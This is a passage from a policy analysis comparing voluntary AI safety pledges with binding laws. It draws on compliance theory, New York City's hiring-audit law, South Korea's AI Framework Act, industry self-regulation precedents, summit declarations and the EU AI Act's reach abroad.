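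This approach allows one company's weaker standard to lower the others'. Suppose two developers block 99 percent of dangerous requests, and each promises only to match the other. If one falls to 95 percent, the other can do the same without breaking its promise. Both can then fall further. A fixed minimum would prevent this, but if only one company kept to it, that company could lose customers to the others.

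Companies also argue that the science is too young for fixed rules. Anthropic found that precise test requirements became outdated, and that a three-month schedule led its staff to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. This is a good reason to leave the choice of tests open, but a weaker reason to leave open whether the company will act on the results. A company can promise to stop if a risk becomes unacceptable without saying years in advance how it will measure that risk.

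OpenAI (2025) raised a different concern about overlapping rules. In August 2025 it asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 does not exempt Code signatories. An exemption would have saved companies paperwork, but it could have left Californians relying on a framework that only the AI Office had seen in full.

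Critics of the February change object most to its effect on trust. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, discusses how far Anthropic broke its promises when it abandoned earlier commitments. Other critics say that if the pledge had always depended on competitors, Anthropic should have made that condition prominent from the start. The exception in version 2.2 partly answers this objection, but few people who knew only the headline promise would have expected it. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project says SB 53 sets a low "floor". A company may choose its own plan and change it when necessary, so it has little excuse for breaking the plan while it is in force.

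*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. The pause is good evidence that a company may choose to stop even without a binding promise to do so. But Anthropic can end the pause whenever it likes, and competitors have no duty to join it.

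Anthropic and many of its critics agree that a rule for all leading developers would work better than separate promises. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties decide whether each developer's case for safety is adequate. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), in which Anthropic's chief executive announced the pause, proposed legislation that would let the government block risky training. California's attorney general and a state senator have since introduced a bill to slow AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*. Under such a law, a company could no longer avoid a duty to stop by rewriting its own framework.

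## Testing what legal force adds to compliance

A voluntary pledge can have a higher compliance rate than a law and still change less, because companies may pledge to do what they already do. Suppose nine of ten companies keep a promise to publish their safety tests, but eight of the nine were already publishing them. The promise changed the conduct of at most one company. If a law requires ten other companies to let outsiders test their models, which none of them did before, and four comply, the law may have changed the conduct of four.

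The safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul show a similar gap. Twelve of the twenty signatories published one, so compliance was 60 percent. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the summit, and Magic did so about seven months before it signed. Signing can therefore have caused at most eight frameworks, or 40 percent of signatories. The true figure could be lower, because some of those eight companies may have planned a framework anyway. But Google DeepMind published its framework only four days before the summit, so the approaching summit may have prompted it.

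### The dispute over why states comply

In the 1990s, international relations scholars disagreed about what high compliance with treaties proves. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that states usually keep their treaties and that enforcement rarely plays a part. They argued that this was because most treaties require little more than states would have done anyway.

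"Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?" (1996) gives the example of a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed school orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district without cuts. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has overlooked that orchestras with less rehearsal time may choose easier music. Governments also choose which treaties to make, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect everyone to break.

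Downs and colleagues therefore ask how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it, which they call its *depth of cooperation*. An analyst can estimate depth from how the states were behaving when they signed, or from the trend before that. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer looks shallow by this measure, despite its precise rules, because most of the cuts in emissions came before ratification. But states may have made some of those cuts because they expected the treaty, and if so, the measure understates its effect.

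On this view, deeper agreements need stronger enforcement because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperating. In the paper's example, two countries with tariffs of 100 percent would both gain from lower tariffs, but each would gain most if only the other cut its tariff. Under the paper's assumptions, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a tariff cut of 5 percent, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

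From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks and allowed ports to detain ships without the right certificate. Detention cost an operator about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. The new rule was also much easier to check, since an inspector can see a tank in port but not a discharge at sea. The case therefore shows that detection and penalties work well together, but not how much each contributed.

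Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, had started from the opposite assumption, that states generally intend to comply. They admitted that no data could prove this but gave three reasons for believing it. Officials save time by following a rule instead of recalculating its costs and benefits. States negotiate treaties that suit their interests. And officials, like most people, feel that they ought to obey the law.

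If so, most failures have causes other than a decision to cheat. A treaty may be ambiguous, a state may lack the capacity to carry it out, or the changes it requires may take years. A government that agrees to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 percent has to regulate power stations and drivers, which takes legislation, inspectors and scientific advice. The remedies are clearer rules, technical help, time and openness about performance. These explanations do not fit every case. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol, an air pollution treaty, was clearly worded, and statistical tests found no sign that states with greater political capacity complied with it better.

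Chayes and Chayes also recognised that compliance can be useless. The parties to the international whaling convention complied fully with their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. They still considered compliance a fair first approximation of effectiveness, since a treaty usually requires conduct that its parties expect to help. This assumption is weaker for AI pledges that let each company set its own thresholds.

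### What the two views predict for AI

Both papers concern states, which no world government can fine, whereas most AI rules apply to companies. Their reasoning still leads to different expectations:

| | If Downs and colleagues are right | If Chayes and Chayes are right |
|---|---|---|
| Promises that companies keep | Cheap ones, close to what they already do | Clear ones that they have the staff to carry out |
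| Promises that companies break | Costly ones, especially when a rival could gain | Vague ones, and those that need missing standards or more time |
| Best way to raise compliance | A likelier or larger penalty | Guidance, technical help and public reporting |

The evidence on AI so far gives some support to each explanation. Anthropic weakened its promise to hold back dangerous models, the most demanding promise in its framework, and cited competition as a reason. This is what Downs and colleagues would expect. IBM and Samsung each published a document after Seoul that fell short of a full safety framework, but they may have honestly disagreed about what the promise required. The EU postponed its high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which is a clear case of limited capacity.

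Neither view explains Mistral's behavior well. Its promise was clear, it had the staff to write a framework, and publishing one costs little compared with training a large model. Mistral may have seen a drawback that outsiders underestimate, such as the legal risk of putting commitments in writing.

### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, is a binding rule with weak enforcement. It requires employers to have an independent auditor check automated hiring and promotion tools every year for bias by race and sex. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law does not require employers to stop using a tool that turns out to be biased.

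The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* by dividing one group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If a tool advances 40 percent of men and 28 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate possible discrimination.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University looked for the audits and notices of 391 employers in October and November 2023. The researchers drew the employers at random from a list made up mainly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates or offered many internships. Acting as job seekers, the students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed. The researchers then removed false positives and emailed employers to ask what the search had missed, which turned up two more audits.

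| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Compliance rates can't be calculated from these percentages, because outsiders can't tell which employers the law covers. A tool is covered only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties. An employer without a public audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool is exempt, or might be breaking the law. The researchers call this uncertainty *null compliance*.

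The compliance rate depends on how many of the 267 employers with jobs in the city used a covered tool. It was 100 percent if only 14 did, about 10 percent if half did, and 5 percent if all did. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The published audits probably also give too favourable a picture. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An unfavourable audit could help a rejected candidate sue for discrimination, so an employer may find it cheaper to risk the city's fine. Withholding an audit for this reason is deliberate non-compliance of the kind Downs and colleagues describe, whereas confusion over which tools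 the law covers is closer to the kind Chayes and Chayes describe.

The law did have some effect. By early November 2024, Gerchick et al. (2025) had found 44 public audit reports, compared with the 19 that Null Compliance found a month after the law took effect. Some of the increase may reflect a more thorough search. One employer told the Null Compliance team that it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. The law changed that employer's conduct, but a count of published audits would not show it.

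The city, meanwhile, was doing little to find violations. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 report by the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, on the first two years of enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department relied on complaints, but 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. It found one problem when it reviewed 32 companies' bias audits, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems among the same 32, though some may have concerned the same company.

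*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that the department received very few complaints in those two years. The department also made little use of the city's technology office, which had agreed to help it evaluate tools. The low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers complied, because a rejected candidate cannot see how much weight an employer gave to a software score.

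The department agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that it has since gained more money and staff, a new research division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, with a record of aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. If the city leaves the wording of Local Law 144 unchanged, this is a good opportunity to measure what enforcement adds, because enforcement capacity would change without a change in the legal duty.

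### South Korea's grace period

South Korea's AI Framework Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies, among other things, to tell users when a product relies on generative AI or on "high-impact" AI, a category that includes some uses in health care and hiring. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations must also assess and reduce risks. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000) for breaches such as failing to inform users or ignoring a government order.

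The Ministry of Science and ICT announced that it would impose no fines for at least a year and would open investigations only in exceptional cases, such as after a death or a serious violation of human rights. In early December 2026 the duties were binding, but fines could not begin before late January 2027.

The ministry also opened a support desk to answer companies' questions. This follows the approach of Chayes and Chayes, who would expect help and clearer guidance to raise compliance before anyone pays a fine. If most companies start informing users only when fines become possible, Downs and colleagues would have the better explanation. But the maximum fine is $20,000, which may be too small to affect a large company's behavior, so a small change in compliance would not prove that penalties are ineffective in general.

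### Evidence from voluntary programmes

The best-studied voluntary programme is Responsible Care, which the American chemical manufacturers' association adopted in the late 1980s, after the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to improve their environmental and safety performance, but the association initially required no outside checks and had no explicit penalties for members that fell behind.

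*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (Andrew King and Michael Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions of members' and non-members' plants, adjusting for size and type of business. Companies that polluted more for their size were more likely to join, and after the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, 2013) estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent relative to similar plants outside the programme. Membership may have improved companies' reputations without requiring them to pollute less.

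Both studies used emissions data that a 1986 federal law required plants to report, whether or not their owners had joined. Without that law, researchers would have had to rely on what members chose to publish, as people who score AI pledges mostly do. A narrow legal duty to report can therefore be valuable even if everything else stays voluntary.

Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant (2021) catalogued 634 voluntary or non-binding AI programmes from 2001 to 2019, including principles, standards and professional guidelines. About two thirds disclosed no enforcement mechanism, though some of these may have had internal checks, because the database covers only public information. It also does not measure whether the remaining third changed anyone's conduct. For example, an organisation can appoint an ethics committee and ignore its advice.

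A more successful programme began after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. American power companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects every plant and grades it. The institute shares the grades with the heads of the other companies, so a poor performer is embarrassed in front of its peers, and a bad grade can raise its insurance costs. A federal regulator with the power to shut plants down backs up the institute. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the following decades. Every operator joined, so nobody can measure the institute's effect by comparing members with non-members. The regulator also became stricter, which may explain part of the decline.

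The nuclear programme had independent inspections, consequences for poor performers, and a regulator ready to step in, all of which early Responsible Care lacked. Nuclear companies also had a strong shared interest in preventing accidents, because another serious one anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash (2003), who compared programmes in four industries, found that the threat of expulsion can keep a programme from attracting the worst performers. Responsible Care later made outside certification a condition of membership.

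Few AI pledges have any of these features. An AI developer that breaks its Seoul promise stays on the list of signatories, and its competitors learn no more about its conduct than the public does.

### Study designs that could isolate legal force

Comparing the White House pledge scores with compliance under a law would show little about legal force, because the companies, duties and evidence all differ. A better study would hold as many of these constant as possible.

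| Design | Possible AI study | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|
| Same company before and after a law | Developers' safety reports in 2025 and 2026, around the start of California's SB 53 | Other events, and companies that prepare early |
| Signatories and similar non-signatories | Safety testing by Seoul signatories and by comparable developers that never signed | Companies choose whether to sign |
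| Companies just above and below a legal threshold | Developers on either side of SB 53's $500 million revenue limit | Very few companies are near the limit, and some may avoid crossing it |
| Same company in two places | An employer's notices for jobs in New York City and Chicago | A company may adopt one policy everywhere |
| Same duty before and after enforcement begins | Model providers before and after the EU gained its powers in August 2026 | Companies may comply early because they expect enforcement |
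| Random inspections | A city checks some employers at random and compares them with the rest | Employers warn one another |

The simplest design compares a company before and after a law takes effect, but it is also the easiest to misread. If developers published more about security in late 2026 than in 2025, the cause could be SB 53, the EU's new powers or the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The comparison can also miss a law's effect, because a company that improved in 2025 in anticipation of the law would show no change in 2026.

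Comparing signatories with non-signatories accounts for events that affect both groups, but companies choose whether to sign. Careful companies may sign because they would have to change little, which makes a pledge look more effective than it is. In Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, the worse polluters were more likely to join, which makes the program look less effective than it is. Researchers can match companies by size, type of model and earlier conduct, but not by how seriously their managers take safety.

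A study can combine the two comparisons in what statisticians call *difference-in-differences*. Suppose companies covered by a law raise their average score for safety testing from 50 to 70, while similar companies outside it go from 40 to 52. The estimated effect of the law is the difference between the two increases:

(70 − 50) − (52 − 40) = 8 points

This comparison removes any permanent difference between the groups and any trend they share. It assumes that both groups would have improved by the same amount without the law, which an analyst can check only roughly by looking at earlier years. The comparison also underestimates the effect if the second group copies the first. Because there are few leading developers, a single company can also shift the result. In a group of 12, one company that improves by 48 points raises the group's average by 4, half of the estimated effect.

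The AI Act can help separate the effect of a legal duty from the effect of enforcement, because its duties on general-purpose models applied from August 2025 but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. A change in companies' conduct at the first date would suggest that the duty itself had an effect, and a change at the second that the enforcement powers did. A study would still need a comparison group, because companies knew both dates in advance and the second came just after the July incidents.

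Assigning inspections at random would give the clearest evidence of how enforcement affects compliance. New York City could choose 100 employers by lottery, send them letters saying it will inspect their hiring tools, and compare their compliance a year later with that of 100 employers that received no letter. This would measure the effect of expecting an inspection under an existing law. To measure the effect of legal force itself, a government would have to bind some companies at random and not others, which few legislatures would accept.

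### Whether pledges lead to law or delay it

Pledges can prepare the way for law by giving legislators tested wording and companies some practice. Chayes and Chayes suggest that a loose first agreement can be the start of more serious attention to a problem. The AI safety framework offers some support for this, since it began as a company practice, became a promise at Seoul and then became a legal duty in California. This sequence does not prove that the pledge caused the law, and the promise to hold back a dangerous model did not carry over into the law.

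Pledges can also reduce the pressure on legislators to act. Companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 said they intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. More than three years later, AI developers were still proposing such legislation to Congress. It is hard to know whether Congress would have acted sooner without the pledges, because it was also divided over how to regulate AI.

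Research on pollution suggests that the threat of law can make voluntary action work. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, found that toxic emissions fell faster in American states where more people belonged to environmental groups and stricter laws were therefore more likely. Companies may have cut pollution partly to avoid regulation. In the paper's economic model, such voluntary cuts can leave the public better off than waiting for a law, because they avoid the cost of passing and enforcing one. The benefit depends on a believable threat, so if a pledge persuades legislators to stop working on a law, companies can lose their reason to keep the pledge.

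### The November 2026 proposals

In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that the law should require developers of the most capable AI models to carry out risk assessments, allow outside testing and have evaluators inside their companies. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

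Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and revise them over time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing a limit.

Both proposals could be deep by the standard of Downs and colleagues. A delay of two or three months is a serious commercial disadvantage when competitors release new models several times a year, and a limit on capability could make a company lose its lead. Their theory predicts that companies would be tempted to break such rules and would follow them only if the penalty outweighed the gain. Under Amodei's proposal, the state could impose that penalty, at least on companies within its jurisdiction. Under the OpenAI proposal, other companies could retaliate by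 abandoning the limits themselves, but that would also hurt companies that had kept to the limits and increase the danger the agreement was meant to reduce.

Companies in several countries could join the agreement and start following it before any legislature votes. But the agreement could require little of them if they set the first limit above anything they expected to build in the next year, because all of them would then comply without changing their plans.

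According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to protect themselves. Expensive tests and waiting periods could burden a new competitor more than Anthropic, though a law can exempt small developers, as SB 53 does. By contrast, The Next Web reported in October that some safety advocates considered a draft bill Anthropic was circulating in Congress weaker than the main bill already there, partly because it would require the government to show a court an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking a model.

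Criticism of the OpenAI proposal has focused on how to measure ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores meaning better prediction. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A company could stay within the limit while improving its model through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful actions and can make a model better at tasks without improving its text prediction.

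Amodei's waiting period looks easier to check, because an inspector could compare the date a model was ready with the date it began helping to build the next one. But the wait applies only to a "much stronger" model, so a law would also need a way to measure strength. Otherwise a company could release several slightly stronger models in a row and never have to wait.

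## Judging how far AI governance reaches

A rule's reach is the range of developers, activities and places over which it can change conduct in practice. An analyst can judge the reach of any document with four questions:

1. Which developers does it cover?
2. At what stage does it apply: training, use inside the company, release or later deployment?
3. In which places does it apply?
4. Can someone with power over those developers act on it?

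Suppose a country requires all developers of general-purpose models to test them before release. Of the twelve such developers, only five have customers, staff or assets in the country, so its regulator cannot enforce the law against the other seven. The law also does not cover models still in training. If the regulator cannot demand the test results, even the five developers within its reach can safely ignore the law.

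| Document | Developers | Stage | Places | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 55 of the AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk | Release and after; earlier stages are disputed | The EU market, wherever the provider is based | AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | The largest developers, by computing power and revenue | Release, and some internal use | Companies within California's jurisdiction | State attorney general |
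| South Korea's AI Framework Act | Developers of models that pass three tests | The model's whole life | The South Korean market | Science ministry, without fines until at least late January 2027 |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Twenty signatories | Training to deployment | Worldwide | Nobody |
| Bletchley Declaration | None, since only governments are parties | None | 28 countries and the EU | Nobody |

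The Seoul commitments cover more stages and places than the three laws, but only the laws can be enforced. The laws also differ on which models carry extra duties. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, though its provider can try to rebut this. South Korea's threshold is ten times higher, and Schwab and colleagues point out that the model must also be state of the art and meet a test of risk severity. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations therefore carries extra duties in the EU but none in South Korea or California.

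The fourth question often decides how far a rule reaches. A government has power over a developer if the company is based in its territory or earns a lot of money there. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) argues that the United Kingdom lacks both the direct influence of the United States over the AI industry and the EU's power to shape markets. A British law could copy Article 55 of the EU AI Act word for word and still have less effect on an American developer than the EU's version, because the company would lose less revenue by leaving the British market than by leaving the EU's.

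### Coverage in twenty jurisdictions

Ten of the 20 jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have no binding provision of their own on general-purpose AI. They name nine of the ten: France, Germany, Japan, Israel, Switzerland, Kenya, Chile, Nigeria and South Africa. The tenth is presumably the United Arab Emirates, whose only two binding provisions apply in a financial free zone in Dubai. Of the 85 binding provisions in the sample, the EU has 26 and Brazil has 18, which together make up 52 percent.

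A country with little AI regulation of its own may rely on another jurisdiction's. An expert told the researchers that Switzerland has so little because it counts on the AI Act's effect outside the EU. The Act covers a Swiss company that sells its model in Germany, but not one that sells only in Switzerland.

The study's abstract reports that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding duty on a model developer to evaluate its model, but the detailed findings include one, Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act. The abstract may leave it out because Article 30 only requires companies to make an effort to have "high-impact" AI verified or certified in advance. Either way, only six of the 136 provisions on evaluation and verification are in binding law.

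Prohibitions are more common, but most of them apply late in a model's lifecycle. Schwab and colleagues sorted prohibitions by what they forbid. A ban on a *use* might forbid campaigns from imitating a candidate with a cloned voice. A ban on a *capability* would forbid systems that can clone a voice without consent, and a ban on an *outcome* would forbid deceiving voters by any means.

| What the prohibition targets | Number | Share in binding law |
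|---|---|---|
| A use | 90 | About half |
| A capability | 24 | About a fifth |
| An outcome | 13 | Not reported |

A regulator can test for a capability before release, but can usually punish a forbidden use only after it has happened, which may be too late for the most dangerous capabilities. The study's sample includes one prohibition on helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none on offensive cyber capabilities. No prohibition in the sample takes effect at a set capability threshold.

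Legislators have good reasons to ban harmful uses of AI rather than capabilities. A voice-cloning system used to deceive voters can also restore speech to someone who has lost it, and a ban on the capability would stop both. Existing criminal law also covers many harmful uses, so a legislature often only has to extend it to material made with AI.

### Why the amount of activity is a poor guide

Schwab and colleagues conclude that the number of documents a government produces says little about how far its governance reaches. Five jurisdictions show why:

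| Jurisdiction | Provisions | Binding provisions | Any binding duty on a model developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 44 | 12 | No |
| United Arab Emirates | 32 | 2 | No |
| Japan | 25 | 0 | No |
| India | 20 | 1 | No |
| South Korea | 16 | 8 | Yes |

South Korea comes last by number of provisions but is the only one of the five that binds model developers. The study's ranking of countries by economic weight, diplomatic influence and similar measures was no better a guide. France came first but has no binding provision of its own, and Peru came second from last but has a binding criminal statute.

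Governments often publish guidance because they have decided not to legislate, so a large number of documents can be a sign of weak law. But counting only binding provisions misses rules that work without legal force, such as Japan's purchasing guideline.

The study's main limitation is that it excludes the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models. It shows that other governments have written little binding law for developers, but developers also face binding law in the two excluded countries. SB 53 binds the largest American developers, and China's interim measures on generative AI require a security assessment of public-facing services that could influence public opinion. If that assessment counts as an evaluation duty, the statement that no jurisdiction outside the EU has one is true only of the study's sample.

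### Breadth and content at the summits

About 60 countries and organisations, including China, supported the declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI produced at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign and raised different objections. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned at the summit against excessive regulation. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security.

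A year later, the declaration from the New Delhi summit won much wider support. Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that 88 countries and international organisations backed it. Bhavsar (2026), in *AI Impact Summit 2026*, lists the United States, China, the EU and the United Kingdom among them. The total rose to 91 in *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy.

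The declaration is mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. CADE describes a platform for exchanging experience, a playbook on training workers and voluntary principles on energy-efficient AI. Security and trust together are one of its seven themes. Fortune described the summit as "thinner on binding commitments" than on investment.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November 2026. The French president's official version is *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). The Dutch government published the text as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), a title easily confused with that of the February 2025 declaration. Six countries and ten companies signed, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The United States, China, Google and Meta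 did not sign, although Google and Meta had joined the Seoul commitments.

| Text | Supporters | US | China | Main content on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Cooperation on the risks of frontier AI |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Work towards thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris declaration, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | No | Yes | Safety as one aim among several |
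| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 88, later 91, countries and organisations | Yes | Yes | Voluntary cooperation on security and trust |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 6 countries and 10 companies | No | No | Outside testing "where appropriate", alerts about serious incidents, ways to shut systems down |

The declaration with the most supporters has little on severe risks, while the Paris Call has the fewest governments behind it and the most concrete safety measures. The table can't show that governments weakened a text to win signatures, because each host chose a different subject. India's emphasis on access to AI would probably have produced a different document even with only ten signatories. The New Delhi text was also non-binding before anyone endorsed it. A revised draft in the files of the Council of the EU, with the list of endorsing countries still blank, already referred to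 "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles". The endorsements therefore did not reduce its legal force, although negotiators may have softened earlier drafts.

A small group can also make weak promises. The Paris Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French Centre for AI Safety (CeSIA) told Stanciuc's publication that it lacked teeth. The call's phrase "where appropriate" lets each company decide when outsiders may test its models, much like "as appropriate" did at Seoul.

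The number of signatories is a poor measure of reach, because a country without AI developers counts as much as the United States. For a text on frontier models, the number of leading developers that have promised something specific is more useful. None have done so under the New Delhi Declaration, whose supporters are governments and international organisations. Several have under the Paris Call, though Google and Meta are not among them.

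### Whether the AI Act changes conduct abroad

The AI Act binds foreign companies that sell in the EU. It is harder to tell whether the Act changes what those companies do elsewhere, a question the law firm Slaughter and May also considers. Scholars call this wider influence the *Brussels effect*. It is *de facto* if companies follow EU rules worldwide because one standard is cheaper than several, and *de jure* if other governments copy the rules.

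Before the EU adopted the AI Act, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) tentatively forecast that parts of it were likely to have both de facto and de jure Brussels effects. They thought a de facto effect was particularly likely at large American companies with high-risk systems. Nobody can test that forecast properly yet, because the high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027. Brookings' early analysis, *The limited global impact of the EU AI Act*, predicted only a limited Brussels effect.

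So far, few governments have copied the Act. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the American think tank CEPA, found two laws in Peru that resemble it and similar drafts only in Canada and Brazil. The Canadian bill has since stalled and the Brazilian one is still in committee. Schwab and colleagues found that no other jurisdiction in their sample had adopted the EU's category of general-purpose models by name. The Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, argues in *Risk without borders* that a law has to be good before others will treat it as a model, and the EU's postponements do not help its case.

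In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Crum (2025) concludes that the Act's influence abroad looks more like *experimentalist governance*, in which jurisdictions try different rules and learn from one another. Crum discusses two conditions for a de facto effect. The company must be unable to escape the rule by moving its business elsewhere, and it must be impractical to make separate products for the EU and other markets.

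The first condition is only partly met. A company can't move European customers to another country, but it can stop serving them. In 2024, Meta withheld from the EU its multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment.

Schwab and colleagues summarise a dispute over the second condition. Christoph argued in 2026 that AI rules are easier to confine to one market than data protection rules were. To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that store and process personal data, and then had little reason to run a weaker system elsewhere. An AI company, however, can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the full documentation. Christoph allows that frontier models may be an exception, because the EU may eventually require changes to the models themselves.

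Iradukunda argued in 2025 that the Code of Practice already requires such changes. On this view, signatories will follow the Code worldwide because its safety measures act on the model itself, and making a separate version for each market would cost too much.

Each argument holds for some duties. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists filtering training data and giving users access in stages among the safety measures a signatory might choose. A company can stage access in Europe alone by changing who may log in, but filtering the training data for Europe alone requires training a second model.

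| Measure | Can a company limit it to the EU? |
|---|---|
| Documents for customers and authorities | Yes, cheaply |
| Staged access | Yes, cheaply |
| Filters on a model's answers | Yes, at moderate cost |
| Filtered training data | Only by training another model |
| Protection of the model's weights | Hardly, since a thief can take a copy from any country |

Suppose training a model costs €400 million, and filtering the data adds €5 million. A company that wants an unfiltered version for the rest of the world has to pay about €400 million for a second training run. It will do so only if it would lose more than that in sales elsewhere by offering the filtered version. If a rule instead requires documentation that costs €3 million, the company can leave it out in other countries without retraining the model.

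The Code does not require every signatory to filter its data, so a company could choose measures that are easy to confine to Europe. Iradukunda's conclusion is therefore too strong for the Code as a whole, but it holds for weight security and any change made during training.

### Leicht's political objection

Even if safety measures are expensive to vary between markets, the EU still has to enforce them. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, AI policy researcher Leicht doubts that it can. Leicht accepts that developing wholly separate products for the EU is infeasible and calls the Code's safety chapter "a very effective implementation tool", but argues that once a rule becomes truly burdensome, a frontier developer can ask the American government for help and use its economic importance to avoid the rule.

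Leicht adds that rules for foreign companies work best when few politicians are paying attention. The GDPR had time to become routine before opposition grew, but AI is already a matter of national strategy. If a European rule forces a company to change its only model, Americans get the changed model too, which gives their government a reason to object.

Events since the essay appeared in early 2026 have not settled the question. The AI Office has sent formal requests for information, but answering them is a small burden for a developer. An order to restrict or withdraw a leading model would be a real test. The €120 million fine on X in December 2025 provides limited and mixed evidence. It shows that the Commission can act against an American company, but later that month the American government barred five Europeans, including former commissioner Thierry Breton, from entering the country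 over what it called censorship of American platforms.

Leicht also doubts that the Code adds much to SB 53. The overlap between the two makes the Brussels effect hard to measure, because a company that publishes a framework worldwide may be doing so to comply with California's law. Researchers could check whether signatories apply a requirement found only in the Code, such as measurable risk tiers, to models they do not sell in the EU.

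Countries without a frontier developer could concentrate on how people use AI within their borders. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that these countries can compete in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Schwab and colleagues observe that most of the 20 jurisdictions already regulate use more than development. A government has real power over use because it can fine a local bank or refuse to buy a product. But rules on use cannot prevent harm that a model causes before anyone outside the developing company uses it.

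### Military and national-security systems

South Korea's law, like the AI Act and the Framework Convention, exempts defence and national security, but a presidential decree specifies which systems qualify. The government can therefore adjust the law's reach without going back to parliament.

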